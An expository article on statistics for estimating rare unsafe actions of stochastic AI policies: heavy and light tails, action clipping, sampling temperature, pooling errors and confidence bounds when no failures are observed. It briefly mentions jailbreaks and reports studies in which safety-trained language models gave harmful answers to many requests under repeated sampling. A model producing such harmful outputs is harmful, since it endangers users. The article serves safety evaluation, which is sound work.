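# Estimating rare unsafe actions of stochastic policies: heavy tails, light tails and extreme-value methods

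## Stochastic policies, tails and why small probabilities matter

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with events too infrequent to count directly. Hydrologists use it for floods, insurers for ruinous claims, and engineers for network breakdowns. For an AI system, the event of interest is an unsafe action, meaning an action or output that the evaluator has defined in advance as unacceptable, either by a threshold on its size or cost or by a yes-or-no judge. Many AI systems choose their actions partly at random, so an unsafe action can have a small but nonzero probability, and whether anyone sees it depends largely on how many times the system runs.

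Developers may test a language model on thousands of examples and then deploy it to answer billions of queries a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this mismatch in scale as a major difficulty in designing evaluations. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) can fail in several thousand attempts before release and still work at least once in the first million attempts afterwards.

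### Policies that draw their actions

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state or input, and the system samples an action from it. One complete run, from the first state or prompt to the end, is called a rollout or episode.

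Robots need continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning (training by reward), describes the usual design, in which a neural network reads the state and outputs a mean torque μ. The controller then adds noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The torque is a = μ + σz, where z is drawn at random from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation σ measures the spread of the torque as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If the mean is 2 newton-metres, σ is 0.5, and anything above 5 damages the arm, the damage threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, and the torque exceeds it about once in a billion draws. If σ is 1, the threshold is only three standard deviations above the mean, and the torque exceeds it about once in 740 draws.

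A language model draws from a finite list of options instead. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat it as a policy in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment appends the token to the text. Appending involves no chance, so the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The same is true of tool calls, because the model writes a command to run code or delete a file as text in an agreed format. If the token that begins a deletion command has probability 1 in 10,000, and each of the ten tokens that complete it has probability 0.9, the whole call has probability 0.0001 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5 in 100,000.

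Both designs rule out few actions. A Gaussian gives some probability to every torque within the motor's limits. The softmax function, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, never returns exactly zero. Unless the operator discards unlikely tokens before sampling, every string within the length limit therefore has some chance of appearing. For most unsafe actions, then, the useful question is how small the probability is.

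### Exceedance probabilities and quantiles

The exceedance probability of a level x is the probability that a random quantity X is larger than x, written P(X > x). A quantile is the level that has a given exceedance probability. For example, the 99% quantile is the level that X exceeds 1% of the time.

*Floods*, a page from the United States Geological Survey, gives the everyday example of a river with a 1 in 100 chance, in any given year, of a flow of 15,000 cubic feet per second or more. The 1% is the annual exceedance probability, and the flow of 15,000 cubic feet per second is the quantile, better known as the "100-year flood". Hydrologists dislike the popular name because people take it to mean that one such flood last year makes another unlikely for a century, when the chance next year is still 1%.

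### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, and its key property is how fast the exceedance probability falls as the level rises. The standard test uses an exponential moment, which is the average of e^(tX) for some positive number t. Since e^(tX) grows exponentially with X, this average is finite only if large values of X are rare enough. Stachurski and Sargent (2022), in *Economic Networks*, call X light-tailed if the average is finite for at least one t > 0, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every t > 0.

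A short argument connects this test to the rate of fall. Whenever X exceeds x, e^(tX) exceeds e^(tx). The average of e^(tX), call it M, must therefore be at least e^(tx) × P(X > x), which rearranges to

P(X > x) ≤ M e^(−tx).

The exceedance probability falls at least as fast as an exponential if, and only if, the moment generating function M(t) is finite for some t > 0.

For the Gaussian, M is exp(μt + σ²t²/2), which is finite for every t. The Laplace distribution, two exponential curves back to back with scale b, has finite M for positive t below 1/b and infinite M from 1/b upward. It is light-tailed because M only has to be finite for some positive t. For the lognormal, a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, M is infinite for every positive t, even though the mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. Student-t distributions have power-law tails, so the exceedance probability falls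 like x^(−ν) for large x, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The Cauchy is the Student-t with ν = 1, and its tail is so heavy that it has no mean or standard deviation. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) classes the Student-t, Cauchy and lognormal as heavy-tailed.

Chance of exceeding the mean by a given number of standard deviations (the lognormal here has a logarithm with standard deviation 1):

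| Distribution | Tail | 3 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | light | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10^23 |
| Laplace | light | 1 in 140 | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | heavy | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Lognormal | heavy | 1 in 55 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Cauchy | heavy | undefined | undefined | undefined |

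(Stachurski and Sargent print 10^−11 for the Gaussian at six standard deviations. The correct value is about 10^−9.)

A distribution can have heavier tails than a Gaussian without being heavy-tailed. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) counts a tail as heavy only if it is heavier than exponential. The Laplace is therefore light-tailed, even though an exceedance at six standard deviations is about 100,000 times as probable under a Laplace as under a Gaussian. An evaluator who finds more extreme values than a Gaussian allows has good reason to reject the Gaussian, but not yet to assume a power law. Wrongly assuming a power law can make estimates far into the tail badly wrong. The exceedance probabilities of the Laplace and the Student-t in the table are practically the same at three standard deviations, but differ by a factor of nearly 600 at ten.

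Kwa and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they scored 30,000 random token sequences with a reward model, a network that grades text. The scores had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, but one diagnostic plot was compatible with either a heavy or a light tail, and another was consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a distribution over finitely many values has a maximum and so cannot, strictly, be heavy-tailed. This applies to any model with a limited context window and to a motor with a torque limit. They therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed model describes it well over its range. This looser definition is probably the only usable one for real policies.

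Whether a tail is heavy or light also affects how much data an estimate needs. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability that a sum of many independent terms exceeds a high level. When the terms have power-law tails, a single huge term usually causes the exceedance, so an estimate from data that stop well short of that size will miss nearly all of the true probability. When the terms are light-tailed, the exceedance comes from many terms that are each slightly high, and the data only have to reach a level that grows like the logarithm of the number of terms. The cost of a rollout is also a sum over its steps, but those steps are rarely independent, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a formula to apply.

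### From one trial to many

Let p be the probability of an unsafe action in one trial. The trial passes safely with probability 1 − p. If n trials are independent, all of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

P(at least one unsafe action) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np). When np is also small, 1 − e^(−np) is close to np. The probability is 0.00995 at np = 0.01 and 0.095 at np = 0.1, so np is a good enough approximation for most purposes at these values. At np = 1 the approximation is poor, because the probability is only about 0.63.

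If an unsafe action has a one-in-a-million probability per trial, the expected number in a million trials is exactly 1. The probability of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and the probability of two or more is about 26%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with a million queries a day. They correctly conclude that such a model produces one harmful output a day on average. However, their footnote also sets 1 − (1 − p)^n approximately equal to np = 1, which would make a harmful output certain every day, when about 37% of days would pass without one. A test of 1,000 trials on the same model would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful output.

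The expected number of unsafe actions, np, is the same whether or not the actions are independent, and it is always an upper bound on the probability of at least one unsafe action. The exact formula for that probability, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes independence, which may not hold because copies of one model that meet the same fault can fail together.

Suppose the robot arm's controller draws a new torque fifty times a second, or 1.44 million times in an eight-hour day. With Gaussian noise and a threshold six standard deviations out, the torque should cross the threshold about once in 700 working days. If the noise came from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the torque would cross it about 150 times a day.

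Repeated draws have a similar effect on real language models. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models that their developers had trained for safety. Under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most likely token and so acts as a deterministic policy, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. They then drew 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0%. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

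An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors also accumulate over repeated draws. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were less common than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but they could still explain part of the rise.

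### How often, how bad, and how both grow

An exceedance probability measures how often something goes wrong but not how badly, and an average hides both. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that incurs zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, under a budget of 25 per episode. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten exceeds the budget fourfold. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects to average-cost limits because a policy can meet them by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe episodes.

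The usual measure of severity is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For the worst 10% of 100 episodes, it is the average of the ten largest costs, which here is 100. If those ten episodes had cost 26 each, the policy would have exceeded its budget just as often, but its CVaR would have been 26. CVaR can also miss very rare accidents. If episodes otherwise cost nothing, an accident that costs 1,000 and happens once in a million episodes adds only 0.01 to the CVaR for the worst 10%. For events that rare, the evaluator needs a far smaller fraction or the exceedance probability itself.

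More trials raise the chance of at least one unsafe action, as the formula above shows, and also how severe the worst one is likely to be. Between n = 1,000 and n = 1 million, the level that a quantity exceeds on average once in n trials rises from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations for a Gaussian, from 4.4 to 9.3 for a Laplace, and from 5.9 to about 60 for a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. A thousandfold larger deployment therefore raises this level by about half for the Gaussian and about tenfold for the Student-t. With language models, a larger deployment also brings more varied queries, and Anthropic found that the probability of harm on the riskiest query rises with the number of queries.

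This suggests that the evaluator should first choose the quantity to study (a torque, an episode's cost or the probability of one harmful reply), because each can have a different tail. The next step is to sample, which is sufficient if the event is common enough to count. Otherwise, the evaluator has to model the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that only a small fraction of observations is informative about the far tail, so extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima and high exceedances, uses less extreme observations to characterise it. This is typically done with the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. The evaluator then checks the fitted tail against data not used in the fit before extrapolating to the scale of deployment, because there are no data beyond the most extreme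 observation with which to correct the model.

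## Choosing the quantity to estimate and finding what tail the policy has

Before sampling, the evaluator has to decide which random quantity to study. For a robot arm, it could be the torque in a given state or the total cost of a rollout. For a language model, it could be the elicitation probability of one input, which is the chance that the model produces the unsafe output when sampled on that input, or how this probability varies across inputs. These quantities can have very different tails, and some have no tail.

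The torque in a given state is the easiest quantity to analyze. A Gaussian policy has an explicit mean and standard deviation in every state, so anyone with access to them can calculate the exceedance probability without sampling. The cost of a rollout is harder, because it depends on the starting state, every action taken and how the environment responds. It may also have an upper limit that doesn't depend on the policy. In the simulated running tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, each step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so no episode can cost more than 1,000.

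An elicitation probability is a single number describing a yes-or-no event, whether the reply is unsafe, and such an event has no tail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one success probability determines the distribution of a binary reward, whereas a continuous reward can be split into a series of threshold events, with each rollout clearing every threshold below its own reward. The probabilities of clearing higher and higher thresholds form the tail. An evaluator can use them to see how fast the probability falls and extend the trend to a threshold that no rollout has reached. A yes-or-no judge provides no such trend, because marking 10,000 replies "harmless" doesn't show how close any of them came to harm. To get a tail, the evaluator needs a graded score for each reply, a cost such as money lost, or a set of inputs with different elicitation probabilities.

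Variation across inputs matters because two models with the same average rate of harmful replies can pose very different risks. Suppose one model answers every prompt harmfully with probability 1 in 10,000. Another answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully with probability 1 in 10, and never answers the rest harmfully. Both average 1 in 10,000. But someone who sends one of the bad prompts to the second model ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, compared with about 0.1% for ten tries on the first model. Forecasts of deployment risk therefore extrapolate the distribution across inputs.

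### Continuous actions and their limits

In continuous control, the designer determines the tail of a single action by choosing the policy family. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (He, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaussian policies as by far the most common. A Gaussian can produce arbitrarily large actions, so something has to bring them within the motor's range.

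The simplest method is clipping, which replaces any draw beyond the limit with the limit itself. If a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) feeds a motor that accepts commands between −1 and 1, then 15.9% of the commands are exactly +1 and another 15.9% are exactly −1. Clipping makes commands above 1 impossible, but it does nothing for lower thresholds. A draw exceeds 0.8 just as often after clipping as before. And all the probability that used to lie beyond the limit now sits on the strongest command the motor accepts, so if that command is itself unsafe, clipping has not helped. (The evaluator should also take care with the definition here, because the probability of a command greater than 1 is zero while the probability of a command of at least 1 is 15.9%.)

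In some trained policies, most actions pile up at the limits of the valid range. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examined a Gaussian policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that about 73% of its sampled actions fell outside that range. That figure comes from one trajectory, so it may not be typical even of that policy. The policy scored 897 on average over 100 episodes, against 913 for a policy that cannot leave the range, so it would be hard to tell from the scores alone that it spent most of its time at the limits.

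*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a study of legged robots, proposes an explanation for why a policy samples actions outside the allowed range. The robot executes the clipped action, but the training update uses the unclipped sample. This mismatch biases the update towards out-of-range actions, so the policy samples more of them, which biases later updates further.

Clipping also changes the practical effect of a heavy tail. The table gives the share of draws that land exactly on an upper limit of 1, for policies centred on 0. The Gaussian's scale is its standard deviation.

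| Policy before clipping | Tail before clipping | Scale 1 | Scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | light | 15.9% | 1 in 10^23 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | heavy | 19.6% | 1 in 940 |
| Cauchy | heavy | 25% | 1 in 32 |

After clipping, none of the three families is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The choice of family hardly matters when the policy is wide, but when it is narrow, a Cauchy policy produces a full-strength command about once every 32 draws, while a Gaussian policy almost never does.

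Squashing is the main alternative to clipping. The policy draws u from a Gaussian and outputs tanh(u), where tanh is an S-shaped function that maps every number into the interval between −1 and 1. The output exceeds a level c exactly when u exceeds the inverse tanh of c, so the exceedance probability is still a Gaussian calculation. For c = 0.99, u has to exceed 2.65, which happens in 0.4% of draws if u has standard deviation 1. If the standard deviation is 3, it happens in 19% of draws. A squashed Gaussian never outputs exactly 1, but it can crowd its draws against the limit all the same. (An evaluator who needs the density of the squashed action must divide the Gaussian density by 1 − a². *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this correction as the main caution for squashed policies, and He and colleagues leave it out of their printed formula.)

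*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) reports this crowding during training. As actions approached the limits, the learned standard deviation grew explosively and training collapsed. Training was much more stable on four simulated control tasks with a truncated Gaussian, which draws only from the part of the bell curve inside the limits.

A Beta policy draws actions from a bounded interval, and two parameters, α and β, set the shape of the distribution. Such a policy can still take near-maximal actions often. The probability of exceeding a threshold close to the upper limit is roughly proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power β. On the interval from −1 to 1, a Beta with α = β = 2 exceeds 0.99 about once in 13,000 draws, while a Beta with α = β = 1, which is flat, does so once in 200.

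*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these families in over 33,000 runs on a control task built from water-treatment plant data. The policies with both high reward and low variation between runs were all Beta policies. Clipped Gaussian and clipped Student-t policies achieved the best available trade-off between reward and variation only at middling rewards, and the squashed Gaussian, a widespread default, did poorly. These results are good reasons to prefer the Beta, but they provide little evidence about safety because the study measured rewards, not how often each policy took extreme actions, and its task has only one state.

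### Tokens

A language model either emits a particular token or does not, so the distinction between light and heavy tails applies only once the output is given a score. The sampling settings still change the probability that the model emits the token.

Sampling at temperature T divides the model's scores by T before the softmax, which raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities at temperature 1 to the power 1/T. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the one that begins a deletion command has probability 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1. Its probability is about 1 in 100 million at temperature 0.5 and about 1 in 100 at temperature 2. The numbers would differ for a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but a modest change in temperature can still change the probability of a rare event by orders of magnitude, and the effect compounds over the tokens of a long output.

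Truncated sampling sets some probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.95, the deletion token gets probability zero whenever more likely tokens already cover 95% of the probability, so the policy cannot produce any output that needs it at that point.

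The rescaling has a smaller, opposite effect on the tokens that survive, making each up to 1/0.95 times as likely, or about 5% more likely. An unsafe output of ten surviving tokens can therefore become up to 67% more likely. Testing with one temperature and truncation rule measures the risk only for those settings.

### Policies that transform Gaussian noise

Many recent robot policies use diffusion or flow matching instead of outputting a mean and a standard deviation. They start from Gaussian noise, which a neural network turns into an action over several steps. The resulting distribution usually has no simple formula, but there is a theorem about its tail.

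A function T is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed quantity is itself light-tailed. For Gaussian noise z the argument is short. Since |T(z)| is at most |T(0)| + L|z|, the output can exceed x only if |z| is large enough, and so

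P(|T(z)| > x) ≤ P(|z| > (x − |T(0)|)/L).

The right-hand side is a Gaussian tail stretched by a factor of L. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out that networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz. Standard normalising flows (networks that transform noise reversibly) therefore cannot turn Gaussian noise into a heavy tail.

Jaini and colleagues also checked this experimentally. They trained a flow called Real-NVP to imitate a target with a heavier tail than its source noise. For each distribution they estimated an exponent γ, where the level exceeded with probability q grows like q^(−γ) as q shrinks. The exponent was 0.15 for the source, 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the trained flow. On these estimates, making the exceedance probability a thousand times smaller raises the level about 270-fold in the target but only 2.8-fold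 in the flow. To get a heavy tail from a flow, a designer has to use either heavier source noise, as Jaini and colleagues did, or a transformation that is not Lipschitz, as *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) does.

The theorem is only partly reassuring, because L can be large. For example, a function that equals e^z up to z = 6 and then continues as a straight line with slope e^6, or about 403, is Lipschitz, so its output is light-tailed. But its exceedance probabilities match those of the lognormal, a heavy-tailed distribution, down to one in a billion. For any deployment below that scale, the evaluator would do better to treat the output as heavy-tailed.

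The theorem also covers only the action, and the damage it causes can have a heavier tail. If damage grows with the cube of a Gaussian torque, it is heavy-tailed, because the probability that the cube exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x^(2/3)/2), more slowly than any exponential. If damage grows with the square, it is still light-tailed.

### Pooling states

Most evaluators pool the actions they record across many states. This can give a badly wrong answer about the policy's tail even when the policy is exactly Gaussian in every state.

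Suppose the mean action is 0 in every state, the standard deviation is 1 in 99% of states and 5 in the other 1%, and an action above 6 is unsafe. In the narrow states, 6 is six standard deviations out and the policy exceeds it about once in a billion draws. In the wide states it is only 1.2 standard deviations out, and the policy exceeds it in 11.5% of draws. Overall,

P(action > 6) = 0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 0.115 ≈ 0.0012.

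Almost all of the risk comes from 1% of the states. If the evaluator pools the actions and fits one Gaussian, the variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24, so the standard deviation is 1.11 and the threshold is 5.4 standard deviations out. The estimated probability of an unsafe action is then about 3.6 in 100 million, which is about 32,000 times too low. For a controller that draws fifty actions a second, the fitted Gaussian predicts about one unsafe action every 20 eight-hour days, while the true rate is about 1,700 a day.

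It would be natural to conclude that the policy has a heavy tail, but it doesn't. A mixture of two Gaussians has finite exponential moments, so it is light-tailed, and an evaluator who switches to a power law will go wrong in the other direction. A power law through the true exceedance probabilities at 6 and at 10 predicts that the action exceeds 30 about 7 times in a million draws. The true figure is about once in 100 billion, so the power law overstates the risk by a factor of roughly 700,000. (A mixture with unlimited variety of scales can be heavy-tailed. The Student-t is one, a Gaussian whose variance is itself random.)

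The evaluator can avoid the pooling error by calculating the exceedance probability separately for each visited state s, using the policy's own mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), and then averaging over states. Among 1,000 independent states, about ten would be wide, which is enough for an estimate typically within a third of the truth. Counting unsafe actions in the same states would give a count of zero about 32% of the time. However, the calculation removes only the noise from sampling actions. If only one state in a million were wide, 1,000 visits would almost certainly miss them, whatever formula the evaluator used for the actions.

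*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real robot data. The residuals are the differences between the actions predicted by policies trained on demonstrations and the demonstrated actions. Pooled over all observations, they had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their size varied with the size of the movement and the stage of the task, so Zhou and colleagues divided each residual by an estimate of the typical residual size for that observation. This made the tails lighter, but they were still heavier than Gaussian.

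Differences between states therefore explain part of the excess but, on this evidence, not all of it. The scale estimates are imperfect, so some of the remaining excess may be variation they missed. "Heavy-tailed" in this work also means only heavier than a Gaussian, so it does not establish the formal tail class. The residuals are prediction errors, which include the inconsistency of the human demonstrators, so they are at best indirect evidence about the actions a policy would sample.

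Zhou and colleagues then trained policies with a Student-t model of the residuals, which reduces the influence of large errors during training. At run time the network outputs one predicted action and does not sample from a Student-t distribution.

### Heavy tails by choice

Some designers want a policy that draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, because occasional extreme actions help it explore. Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search*, argued for this with a modified version of a standard problem in which a car moves between two hills. A goal worth 10 points is close to the start, and one worth 500 is far away in the other direction. The action is the car's speed, between −20 and 20, and each step subtracts the square of the speed from the score.

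With the scale fixed at 3 for both policies, the Gaussian policy settled on the nearby goal, while the Cauchy policy reached the distant one and earned much higher returns. Bedi and colleagues plot these returns over 1,000 training episodes. Cauchy policies also learned faster than Gaussian ones early in training on sparse-reward versions of two simulated robot tasks.

The size of the jumps explains the result. If the policy is centred on zero and the environment clips the speed, a Cauchy with scale 3 hits one of the limits in about 9.5% of draws, while a Gaussian with standard deviation 3 does so in about one draw in 40 billion. The Cauchy's frequent large jumps are very useful for finding a distant reward, but they are a serious concern if full speed is dangerous. Without the speed limit, the average penalty per step under the Cauchy would be infinite.

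Bedi and colleagues' theory has a similar trade-off. Under their assumptions, shrinking the noise makes the time to escape a poor local optimum grow polynomially for heavy-tailed policies and exponentially for Gaussian ones, but the guaranteed convergence rate is slower for heavy tails. They also tested a "moderate-tailed" policy whose density falls like e^(−|a|^1.3). Its tail is heavier than a Gaussian's but still light by the exponential-moment test.

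Bedi and colleagues estimated the tail index α from the policy gradients, the noisy updates that training applies to the network, and not from the actions. The index is 2 for a Gaussian and 1 for a Cauchy, and lower values mean heavier tails. In a second, simpler task, the estimate was about 1 with the Gaussian policy and about 0.2 with the Cauchy policy. A Gaussian policy has Gaussian actions by definition, so the estimate of 1 for its gradients shows that heavy-tailed gradients are not evidence of heavy-tailed actions.

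### Testing the mean action

Exploration is useful mainly in training, and operators often switch it off afterwards. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) describes this deterministic mode, in which a Gaussian policy outputs its mean and a Beta policy outputs α/(α + β). Many evaluations also use it. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained navigation policy with its mean action for 100 episodes, each with a new task layout, so none of the variation in cost they measured came from sampling actions.

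Testing the mean action is appropriate if the deployed robot also uses it. If the robot samples its actions instead, the test leaves out the randomness that can make them unsafe. The robot arm that exceeds its damage threshold about once in 740 draws has a harmless mean torque, so this test would miss the damaging draws. In the mixing example above, the mean action is 0 in all states, so the test would never find an unsafe action. Greedy decoding also removes the sampling randomness from a language model, and Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to far more requests once they sampled repeatedly.

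Testing the mean action can also make a safe policy look dangerous. He and colleagues study mixture policies, which combine several Gaussians and so can favour two separate actions in the same state. Suppose such a policy steers round an obstacle by choosing −1 or +1 with equal probability and a small spread. Its mean action is 0, which steers straight ahead, so a test of the mean would hit the obstacle every time, even though the sampled policy would almost never hit it.

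## Sampling directly, and what zero observed failures shows

A policy that samples its actions in deployment should also sample them in testing. The simplest way to estimate how often it acts unsafely is to decide which actions are unsafe, draw n independent rollouts, count the number k that contain an unsafe action, and report k/n with an interval that reflects how far off the estimate could be.

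The evaluator has to fix the unsafe set and n before the test. Someone who keeps sampling until they get 3,000 rollouts in a row without a failure will eventually succeed, however often the policy fails. The rollouts also have to be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this procedure to reinforcement-learning policies, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode so that nothing carries over from the last one. Unsafe actions that the judge misses also lower the count. If the judge detects half of them, k/n will on average be half the true rate, and the evaluator has to double any upper limit on that rate.

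### Zero failures

Suppose all n rollouts are safe. A policy with failure probability p produces this result with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3.0, the bound is very nearly 3/n for large n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), their main message was that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

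The bound means that any policy with a failure probability above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of n samples. A test with no failures does not make it 95% likely that p is below 3/n.

When failures do occur, the evaluator also wants to know how precisely k/n measures p. Each rollout is a yes-or-no event with variance p(1 − p), so the average of n rollouts has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

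√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures the evaluator sees and hardly at all on the number of safe rollouts. The relative error is about 50% with four failures and about 10% with 100.

| Failure probability | Rollouts to bound it at 95%, if none fails | Rollouts to bound it at 95%, if one fails | Rollouts to measure it with 10% relative error |
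|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 100 billion |

At one rollout per second, the clean tests in the second column would take 50 minutes, five weeks and 95 years.

How much a test with no observed failures should change an evaluator's beliefs depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur considers a model tested on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, and compares harmful response rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A test with no harmful responses is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so an evaluator who gave the higher rate a 50% chance before the test should still give it about 44% afterwards. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%.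 Kaur reasonably concludes that benchmarks of this size are informative about common harms but nearly useless for certifying that rare ones are absent.

### Intervals for a handful of failures

The most familiar interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately Gaussian. Writing p̂ for k/n, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

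With no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the Gaussian interval runs from 0 to 0. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, has the same defect, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. With one, two or three failures, the lower limit of the Gaussian interval is negative.

The interval also misses the true rate far too often. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator draws 1,000 rollouts, 37% of tests have no failures, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Coverage would be no better with a million rollouts and a failure rate of one in a million, because the expected number of failures, np, is still 1.

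The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of k instead of the approximation. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every n and every p. With zero failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a lower figure because it assigns the whole 5% error to the upper limit. Safety evaluators usually want this one-sided bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found, with harmful outputs, that the limits can change abruptly as samples accumulate. For example, a single failure at the end of a long test with no earlier failures raises the one-sided bound from 3.0/n to 4.7/n.

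A Bayesian evaluator instead starts with a prior distribution for p and updates it on the results. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the updated distribution is a Beta with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and its middle 95% is the interval. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that p is in the interval with 95% probability.

The table compares the three for 10,000 samples, with all limits in failures per 10,000.

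| Failures in 10,000 | Gaussian | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.24 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.5 to 18.4 |

(Angell and colleagues give the exact interval for the last row in a footnote, but they print its upper limit as 1.8 in 10,000, which is below the estimate itself.)

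The exact and Bayesian upper limits agree closely here because the Bayesian limit uses a uniform prior. With no observed failures to outweigh it, the prior strongly affects the limit. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After a test with no failures, it gives a one-sided bound of about 1.9/n instead of 3/n.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Gaussian intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bayesian and Wilson intervals did well at all sizes. Wilson intervals use a modified Gaussian formula that remains usable near 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian or Wilson intervals over Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide.

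The 92.5% figure overstates how reliable the Gaussian interval is for safety work, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so few of the simulated events were rare. At a true rate of 1 in 100, the Gaussian interval for 100 questions contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the Gaussian interval is always safe, and none exists for rare events, because the interval's reliability depends on the number of failures.

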